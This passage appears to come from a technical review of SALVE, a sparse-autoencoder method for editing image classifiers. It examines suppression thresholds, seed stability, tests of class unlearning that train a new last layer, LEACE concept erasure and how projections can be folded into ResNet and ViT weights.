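He attributes the levelling off to entanglement, where several features support the same class and suppressing the dominant one leaves the others' contribution. This is plausible, but any such plateau is temporary unless some decoder entries are exactly zero, because the factor for every nonzero entry reaches zero at a high enough α. If no entry is exactly zero, only the biases then remain, and the network predicts the class with the highest bias for every image. Accuracy is 100% on that class and 0% on the other nine. The shape of a curve at high α is therefore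 weak evidence of how much a class relies on its feature.

### One hundred classes

As a harder test, Flovik trained the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, where it reached about 80% accuracy. He kept the autoencoder settings he had used for Imagenette. Fewer features were specific to a single class than on Imagenette. One was strongly active for babies, boys and girls, while another responded mainly to aquarium fish.

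He suppressed the aquarium-fish feature, and accuracy on that class fell. Side effects on the other 99 classes were limited at moderate α but grew at higher values. Steering along the same feature gave nearly the same pattern. He infers from this that the autoencoder limits the quality of the edit, and that better autoencoders are the main way to improve it.

The match between the two methods shows that something they share causes the side effects. It could be the feature, but they also share the classifier, the layer and the class. Changing only the autoencoder would isolate its role, but Flovik leaves that to future work.

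For steering, the algebra supports him. The last layer's weight matrix W has 100 rows and 512 columns. If its rows are linearly independent, the vector

v = −t Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹eᵢ

gives Wv = −t eᵢ, where eᵢ has a one for aquarium fish and zeros elsewhere. Adding v to the penultimate activation lowers the aquarium-fish logit by t and leaves the other 99 alone. A steering direction without side effects therefore exists, and the autoencoder simply didn't find it. But computing this direction takes only the classifier's weights, and its effect is the same as lowering one bias.

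The form of SALVE's edit also contributes to the problem, because it scales each coordinate for every class. If each class had its own coordinates, ten classes could have 51 each, but 100 classes could have only five. The 100 classes therefore almost certainly share many coordinates, and a perfect feature would not change that. Editing only the aquarium-fish row, as suggested earlier for petrol pumps, would avoid the problem with the same autoencoder. An image of another class could then lose its label only if its aquarium-fish logit rose above the rest.

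### Ten autoencoders, nearly the same edit

Whether an edit depends on the autoencoder's random seed matters to anyone who stores the edit permanently. Flovik got nearly the same suppression curves for churches from ten autoencoders that differed in their starting weights and data order. Although each autoencoder learned a different set of features, the same classes were the hardest to suppress.

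He relates this to earlier findings on the stability of sparse features, citing *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025), but that paper's main result is that autoencoders differing only in their seed learn largely different features. Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of a single feature in the other autoencoder. For the language model Pythia 160M, 42% of about 32,000 features were shared, and for Llama 3 8B, 30% of about 131,000.

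The two results are compatible because Flovik compared the effects of edits, not the features. Two sets of features can look different just because their order or signs differ, and neither affects SALVE. His autoencoders are also of a more reproducible kind, since Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between smaller autoencoders and between those trained with an ℓ1 penalty.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often each autoencoder feature reappears across seeds in language models. In their main experiment, they trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2. They call a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. Stable features carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. Removing unstable features had little effect, even when they removed four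 times as many to make up for their lower activity. The unstable features also lay in a region of activation space that barely changed between runs, so each autoencoder seems to divide the same region differently. One would expect a dominant class feature to be stable.

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, found similar differences between types of autoencoder in the vision model DINOv2. They matched the decoder columns of four runs and averaged the cosine similarities. They also proposed a "relaxed archetypal" autoencoder, which builds each column as a weighted average of typical activations plus a small correction.

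| Autoencoder | GPT-2: stable / unstable features (%) | GPT-2: variance explained (%) | DINOv2: average similarity | DINOv2: variance explained (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ReLU with ℓ1 penalty | 81.0 / 0.3 | 83.3 | 0.71 | 83.9 |
| Top-k | 52.2 / 9.8 | 89.2 | 0.54 | 89.5 |
| JumpReLU | 62.0 / 3.4 | 88.4 | 0.54 | 89.9 |
| Relaxed archetypal | not tested | not tested | 0.93 | 89.3 |

Flovik recommends top-k and JumpReLU autoencoders for larger tasks. They reconstruct activations better, but switching to them could make the edit depend more on the random seed.

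Similar effects are weak evidence of similar features. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of training data for autoencoders on language models. They tested whether removing a class's features affects mainly that class, and found similar scores with 5 million and 500 million activations. But for one autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B, the share of features that closely matched those of the 500-million run was 2% with 5 million activations and 29% with 50 million.

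The distinction matters most for secondary features such as the tower feature, which Flovik did not test across seeds. In one example from Fel and colleagues, the second most important feature for "rabbit" in one run had no real counterpart in another (cosine similarity 0.58). Before storing an edit along such a feature, an editor should check that the feature also appears in a second autoencoder.

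### The classifier's own training

Retraining the classifier changed the results much more than retraining the autoencoder did. Flovik fine-tuned several ResNet-18 networks on Imagenette with different starting points and settings, and the classes that were hard to suppress varied from network to network.

Batch size, the number of images per optimizer update, had a strong effect. With batches of 8 to 16 images, moderate values of α brought accuracy on every class close to zero. With batches of 64 to 128, α_crit rose for many classes, and only some could be fully suppressed. In a few of these networks, accuracy partly recovered at higher α. The biases may help explain this, because only they matter at very high α, so a class with a high bias could recover.

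Flovik hypothesizes that large batches lead training to sharper minima, where the loss rises steeply when the weights change, and that networks there have more entangled features. But he measured neither sharpness nor entanglement, and batch size also affects how many updates a network receives. If he kept the ten epochs of his main experiment, a network with batches of 16 received about 5,900 updates and one with batches of 128 only about 740. Neural collapse takes time to develop, so training may have stopped before the large-batch networks' classes separated. Training these networks for as many updates as the small-batch ones would test this.

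The comparison between architectures has the same problem. Flovik fine-tuned the ViT with half as many updates as the ResNet-18 and a tenth of the learning rate (five epochs at 10⁻⁵, against ten at 10⁻⁴). Like the large-batch ResNets, the ViT has widely spread thresholds and some resistant classes. Comparing one network of each kind can't show that the transformer architecture is responsible.

A ViT's penultimate activations can be negative, unlike a ResNet-18's, so two images can have activations that point in partly opposite directions. The simplified rank-one edit can only lower the church logit on a ResNet-18, but on a ViT it could raise the logit for some images. Flovik ran that baseline only on the ResNet-18.

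### The sparsity penalty

The ℓ1 penalty weight λ determines how many features represent a class. Flovik found that when λ is too low, several features activate for one class, and suppressing any one of them is not enough. For example, if two coordinates each contribute half of the church logit and each has its own feature, suppressing one feature leaves half the logit at any α, and the photo may keep its label. When λ is too high, the features for some classes may never activate, leaving nothing to suppress.

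The best value of λ depends on the classifier, and one that suits a small-batch network may not suit a large-batch one. Some of the resistance to editing in the batch-size result may therefore come from a poorly tuned autoencoder.

A higher λ can also change the thresholds without improving the features, because it rewards longer decoder columns more strongly and Flovik's autoencoder doesn't limit their length. Thresholds from autoencoders with different λ, including those for the ResNet-18 and the ViT, therefore aren't on the same scale.

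### Larger and harder tests

Flovik did not test SALVE on ImageNet, with newer autoencoders, or on images close to a decision boundary. He also did not try the tower edit on the ViT or test the ViT on CIFAR-100.

On ImageNet, in general no steering vector would lower just one logit. The rows of W can't be linearly independent, because there are 1,000 classes but only 512 penultimate coordinates in a ResNet-18 and 768 in a ViT-B/16. Lowering one bias still works, so the case for removing a class that way gets stronger as the number of classes grows.

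Training autoencoders at this scale is feasible. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) trained them on 1.2 million ImageNet images and fitted linear classifiers to the autoencoders' features. Using these features instead of the original activations lowered accuracy from 80.1% to 78.3% for a ResNet and raised it from 83.2% to 83.8% for DINOv2. The type of autoencoder made little difference.

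That test uses all the features together, whereas SALVE relies on one. The type of autoencoder may matter more when few features are used. In *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (2026), a newer design scored 10.9% on ImageNet with a single feature kept, and a ReLU autoencoder scored 3.1%. With all 49,152 features, the scores were 65.1% and 63.7%.

How well a feature matches the classifier's weights is more relevant to editing. For each class, Fel and colleagues found the decoder column most similar to the class's weight vector, then averaged these similarities over all classes. With their largest dictionaries, top-k autoencoders scored 0.31 on a ResNet-50 and 0.29 on a ViT, while relaxed archetypal autoencoders scored 0.62 and 0.50. The relaxed archetypal autoencoders are also the most reproducible, so they are a better candidate for SALVE than the types Flovik suggests,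 although Fel and colleagues did not use them for edits.

A test on close calls, like the one for the ten editing methods, would be most informative on the ViT. If the ViT's decision boundary lies near the data, small shifts in the other nine logits could change many answers on close calls, while accuracy on Imagenette's easy photos would hardly change.

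## What remains in the network after the output has changed

SALVE's edits are permanent in that they are saved in the weights, but they don't remove the information the network used to recognise churches. No edit confined to the last layer can do that, because the backbone still computes the same 512 numbers for every photo. Anyone with the weight file and some labelled photos can replace the edited last layer with a newly trained one and get the same result as if the network had never been edited.

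A rank-one edit to the last layer, steering just before that layer, and lowering a bias all leave the backbone unchanged, so other tasks that use the backbone are unaffected. For example, a photo archive that uses the penultimate activations to find similar pictures will still group churches together after the classifier has stopped labeling them as churches.

The purpose of the edit determines whether what remains in the network is a problem. It doesn't matter in a photo app that shows only labels, but it does when a company publishes its weights after promising to remove the influence of certain photos.

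### Training a new last layer on an unlearned network

Research on class unlearning has tested how much information about a class remains in a network that no longer predicts it. Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric For Strong Unlearning*, first showed that a last-layer edit can easily pass the usual tests. They froze the backbone of a ResNet-18 and trained its last layer on CIFAR-10 to copy the original network's outputs, with the removed class's logit set to minus infinity.

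This method took 6.2 seconds. Of the six methods compared, it did best on a test of whether one can tell from the outputs if an image was in the training data. It came second in how closely its outputs matched those of a network retrained without the class.

Jeon and colleagues then gave each unlearned network a new last layer, which they trained on 2% of the data while the backbone stayed frozen. The network retrained without the class reached at most 41% accuracy on it. Networks edited with three published unlearning methods, which had passed the output tests, recovered to more than 82%.

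In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) did a similar experiment but trained the new last layer on the full dataset. The table shows their mean results for removing one CIFAR-10 class from a ResNet-18.

| Network | How it unlearns | Removed class, own last layer (%) | Removed class, new last layer (%) | Other classes, own last layer (%) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | – | 93.98 | 94.02 | 93.98 |
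| Retrained | Trains from scratch without the class | 0.00 | 77.35 | 94.74 |
| Random labels | Trains on the class's images with random labels | 0.00 | 92.49 | 92.93 |
| SalUn | Does the same, but changes only the most relevant weights | 0.00 | 92.57 | 93.19 |
| SCRUB | Moves away from the original network's outputs on the removed class and copies them elsewhere | 0.00 | 74.79 | 91.37 |
| NegGrad+ | Increases the loss on the class while training on the rest | 0.00 | 67.09 | 92.85 |

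The retrained network is the essential comparison because it never saw the removed class. With a new last layer, it still recognised 77% of the images in that class, because features learned from other classes also help with this one. On CIFAR-100, it did better on the removed class than the original network, at 85% against 75%. High accuracy with a new last layer is therefore weak evidence that a network has kept something specific to the removed class. The test with 2% of the data separates the networks more clearly, since a good classifier for a new class takes more examples to train from general features.

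Gao and colleagues also repeated the unlearning while training only the last layer. For most methods, accuracy on the removed and remaining classes was about the same as when they trained the whole network. With random labels on CIFAR-10, for example, training only the last layer gave 0% accuracy on the removed class and 93.4% on the others.

Gao and colleagues explain this with neural collapse, which also turns each class's weight vector towards the class's average activation. In the unlearned networks, the removed class's images still formed a cluster, but the class's weight vector no longer pointed towards it. For a simplified version of NegGrad+, they prove that when the activations are fixed, the best solution has the vector pointing the opposite way.

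During unlearning, Gao and colleagues set each class's weights equal to its average activation, so that the last layer cannot change independently of the backbone. Combined with UNSIR, a method that trains on noise designed to disrupt the removed class, this lowered accuracy on that class to 31% with a new last layer. The network's own last layer still recognised 13% of the class, and accuracy on the other classes was 91.8%. Their table also shows that on CIFAR-10, the versions based on random labels and SalUn recovered to about 85%, which contradicts their claim that such versions consistently retain less than a retrained network.

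### Comparing activations with those of retrained networks

Training a new last layer tests whether the activations can separate the removed class. A comparison with retrained networks tests whether they have changed in the way that leaving out the class would have changed them. The usual measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA). If the rows of X and Y hold two networks' centred activations for the same images, then

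CKA = ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ / (‖XXᵀ‖ ‖YYᵀ‖)

where ⟨·,·⟩ multiplies two matrices entry by entry and sums the results. The matrix XXᵀ records how similar each pair of images looks to the first network. CKA is 1 when both networks have the same pattern of similarities, even if they use different coordinates.

Kim, Cha and Kim (2025), in *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, used nine methods to remove 100 random ImageNet classes from a ResNet-50. All nine left activations closer to those of the original network than to those of a network retrained without the classes. Pseudo-labelling, which trains each unwanted image towards the remaining class that the original network ranked highest, was one of the best methods judged by outputs. It cut accuracy on the removed classes to 1.0%, while accuracy on test images of the other classes was 76.9%, compared with 75.6% for the retrained network.

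The backbone of the pseudo-labelled network had barely changed. Kim and colleagues tested it on a task with 200 bird species, classifying each photo by the labels of the five photos with the most similar activations. The original network scored 43.4%, the pseudo-labelled one 43.3%, and the one retrained without the 100 removed classes 36.9%. The pseudo-labelled network had therefore kept what it learned about birds from those classes.

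Changing the backbone can easily damage the network. Three of the nine methods lowered test accuracy on the remaining classes to between 11% and 19%. The activations of the networks they produced resembled neither the original network's nor the retrained one's, so distance from the original is a poor measure of whether unlearning succeeded.

A single retrained network is also an imprecise reference, because two training runs on the same data produce different activations. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, therefore retrained ten ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 without one class. On images of that class, the average CKA similarity was 0.80 among the retrained networks and 0.58 between them and the original network. The best of the seven unlearning methods raised the second figure to 0.63, while an edit to only the last layer would leave it at exactly 0.58.

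Yong and colleagues then fine-tuned the networks on five images of the removed class and counted the epochs until accuracy on it reached 90%.

| Network | Runs that recovered | Epochs needed | Accuracy on other classes at that point (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Retrained | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58 |
| SSD | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83 |
| POUR-D | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78 |
| SCRUB | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0 |
| Amnesiac | 0 of 3 | – | – |

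Networks edited with SSD and POUR-D recovered the class faster than the retrained networks and lost less accuracy elsewhere, which suggests that they had kept something useful. SCRUB's fast recovery means little, because a network that assigns every image to that class also scores 100% on it. With three runs per method, the differences between methods are uncertain.

Edited language models can return to an old answer without retraining. In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) edited facts in language models and then put text about the old answer before the question. Models that had passed the standard tests often gave the old answer again, partly because attention heads in later layers still supplied it. The reported rates are high, but they come from cases selected for this failure and so do not measure how common it is. In an image classifier,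 no later layer can restore the old answer after a last-layer edit, but after an edit in the middle of a ViT, later attention layers might.

### Erasing a concept from the activations

The null-space constraints in X-Edit limit the edit's effect on other inputs but do not erase anything from the network. Concept erasure also uses projections, but applies them to the activations so that a linear classifier can no longer detect a concept there.

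Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in *Null It Out* (2020), removes a concept from a network's activations in rounds. Each round trains a linear classifier to detect the concept, then removes each activation's component along that classifier's weight vector. The classifier then gives every image the same score. Another classifier may still detect the concept along a different direction, so the next round trains a new one on the projected activations. The procedure stops when a new classifier does no better than guessing. Each round removes a direction that may also carry other information, and Flovik notes that networks often need fine-tuning after INLP to keep their performance.

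RLACE, which *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) discusses alongside INLP, trains a linear classifier to recover a concept while training a transformation to prevent that recovery. The transformation can remove only a limited number of directions.

*LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) gives a formula for editing activations that needs no rounds of training. Let x be an image's activations, and let z be 1 if the image has the concept and 0 otherwise. The covariance Cov(x, z) points from the average activation without the concept to the average with it. Among all maps of the form Ax + b that make the covariance between the edited activations and z zero, LEACE picks the one that changes the activations least, in expected squared distance.

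For an invertible Σ, this is the same problem as the rank-one edit. Write A = I + Δ, where I is the identity matrix, and choose b so that the mean stays the same. The expected squared change is then tr(ΔΣΔᵀ), and the condition is Δδ = −δ. LEACE is therefore a rank-one edit of the identity matrix, with δ as the key, zero as its new value and Σ in place of C:

r(x) = x − δ · δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ).

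*MidSteer* (2026) shows that steering to delete a concept is the special case of LEACE in which the activations have mean zero and Σ is the identity. The formula then reduces to removing the component of x along δ.

Oracle LEACE, a variant that requires the concept label for each image, can make a smaller change. A permanent edit to a classifier cannot use it, because new images arrive without labels.

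#### What the guarantee covers

When the covariance is zero, images with and without the concept have the same average activation, m. A linear classifier gives an image with activation x the score wᵀx + c. If the loss is convex, as cross-entropy is, then by Jensen's inequality the classifier's average loss on each group is at least the loss at that group's average score, which is wᵀm + c for both groups. So no linear classifier can have a lower average loss than the best one that gives every image the same score.

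*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can rank images with the concept above those without it more often than chance, even when the two groups have equal averages.

A nonlinear classifier can still recover a concept that LEACE has erased. Suppose one coordinate remains after erasing "church", and its value is 0 for churches, −1 for petrol pumps and 1 for golf balls, with equal numbers of each. Churches and the other images both average 0, so LEACE's condition holds, but a classifier can still identify every church by checking whether the coordinate is near 0.

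A new three-class last layer can do this too. If x is the remaining coordinate, the logits can be 0.5 for "church", −x for "petrol pump" and x for "golf ball". The highest logit then gives the correct label for all three classes. This is consistent with LEACE's guarantee, which applies to one linear score for churches against everything else, because choosing the highest of several linear scores is a nonlinear decision.

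This is a serious gap when the goal is to remove a class. On Imagenette, LEACE would move the average activation of the church images to the average of the other images, but the other nine classes might still form separate clusters around it. A new ten-class last layer could learn to recognise churches as the images in the middle. Applying LEACE to all ten class labels would close the gap, but it would also make the average activations of all ten classes equal, so no linear last layer could learn to classify better than by guessing.

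#### Damage to correlated concepts

Erasing one concept can also weaken another that often appears with it. Let x₁ be 1 for water birds and −1 for land birds, and let x₂ be 1 for water backgrounds and −1 for land. Suppose that both values are equally common for each coordinate, and that the bird matches its background in 90% of photos. The covariance of x₁ and x₂ is then 0.8, and erasing the background with LEACE gives

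r(x) = (x₁ − 0.8x₂, 0).

The bird coordinate falls from 1 to 0.2 for a water bird on water and grows to 1.8 for a water bird on land. The evidence about the bird is therefore weaker in nine photos out of ten, and small variations in the activations could now change the answer in those photos.

Setting only x₂ to zero would have left the bird coordinate intact, but a linear classifier could still have predicted the background from the type of bird with 90% accuracy. An editor who only wants the image classifier to stop relying on the background may not need LEACE's stronger guarantee.

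*Erasing the Wrong Thing* describes SPLINCE as adding the condition that the activations keep their covariance with the main-task label. In this example, SPLINCE keeps the same combination x₁ − 0.8x₂ and rescales it. The rescaling could help an existing last layer, but a newly trained one would have no more information than after LEACE.

### Storing a projection in the weights

To make an erasure permanent without adding a layer, an editor has to fold the projection P into the network's existing weights. Replacing the last layer's weights W with WP gives the right logits but leaves the penultimate activation x unchanged, so a new last layer trained on x can still use the concept. Removing the concept from the activation requires folding P into the layers that produce x.

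A projection that applies the same change at every position can be moved back through a linear step, such as averaging a feature map over its positions. It can also be moved back through batch normalization in a trained network, which rescales each channel by stored constants. It can't be moved back through a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, because mixing coordinates before the ReLU gives a different result from mixing them after it.

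In a ResNet-18, a ReLU comes just before the final average pooling, so an editor generally can't fold a projection of the penultimate activation into earlier weights. The editor could store the projection as an additional layer, but anyone with the weight file could bypass it.

In a vision transformer, layer normalization is also an obstacle, because a projection before it usually changes the vector's standard deviation by a different factor for each image. No fixed matrix after the normalization can then reproduce the projection's effect exactly.

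Skip connections cause a different problem. A feed-forward layer in a ViT adds its output Fa to the token's existing vector h, where a is the vector of the layer's intermediate activations and F is its second weight matrix. Replacing F with PF changes the sum to h + PFa, so anything h already contains about the concept passes through unchanged.

To keep a direction out of the tokens at every depth, an editor would have to apply P to everything added to them. In a ViT-Base, this includes the map from patches to tokens, the position vectors, the initial [CLS] vector, and the two output matrices in each of the twelve blocks, together with their biases. Each token is then a sum of vectors without that direction. But this changes the inputs to every block, which could harm unrelated predictions, and the nonlinear steps may rebuild the concept along other directions.

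A projection P is convenient to add at three of ResNet-18's blocks, where the skip connection has its own small convolution and the block's input therefore goes only to convolutions. Folding P into both the skip's convolution and the block's first convolution keeps the chosen direction from reaching any later layer. This changes the penultimate activations, although the later layers could still pick up nonlinear traces of the concept.

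### Moving a sparse-feature edit into deeper layers

Flovik leaves extending SALVE to deeper layers for future work. Moving an edit deeper does not necessarily erase more. For example, SALVE's scaling factors are never negative, so unlike a projection, they have the same effect whether applied before or after a ReLU: max(0, ma) = m · max(0, a) for any m ≥ 0.

If all the factors are positive, an editor can move the whole edit from the last layer of a ResNet-18 into its last two blocks. For coordinate j with factor mⱼ, the editor takes the batch-normalization constants that set channel j of each block's output, including those on the first block's skip connection, and multiplies them by mⱼ. The editor then divides the weights for input channel j in the second block's first convolution by mⱼ, which keeps the rest of the computation the same. The penultimate activation becomes mⱼxⱼ, so the original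 last layer gives exactly SALVE's logits.

The edit changes the activations, but a new last layer can undo it by dividing each coordinate's weights by that coordinate's factor, mⱼ. Only a factor of zero removes a coordinate's information, and most of the ResNet-18's factors were still positive at α_crit. A zero factor also can't be moved before the second block, because the block would lose that channel as an input and dividing by zero can't restore it.

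In a ViT, moving the edit is simpler if the autoencoder reads the [CLS] vector after the final layer normalization. The editor multiplies that normalization's stored gain and bias for coordinate j by mⱼ, and a factor of zero removes the coordinate from the penultimate activation. The vector just before the normalization still contains the coordinate's information, so someone could recover it by training a new classifier on that vector.

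A deeper version of SALVE would therefore need to be tested for whether the church class can be recovered, as well as for accuracy. Following Jeon and colleagues, an experimenter could freeze the edited backbone, train a new last layer on a small share of the photos, and compare its accuracy on churches with that of a network retrained without church photos. If the edited network did much better, the edit would have left in place information learned from churches.
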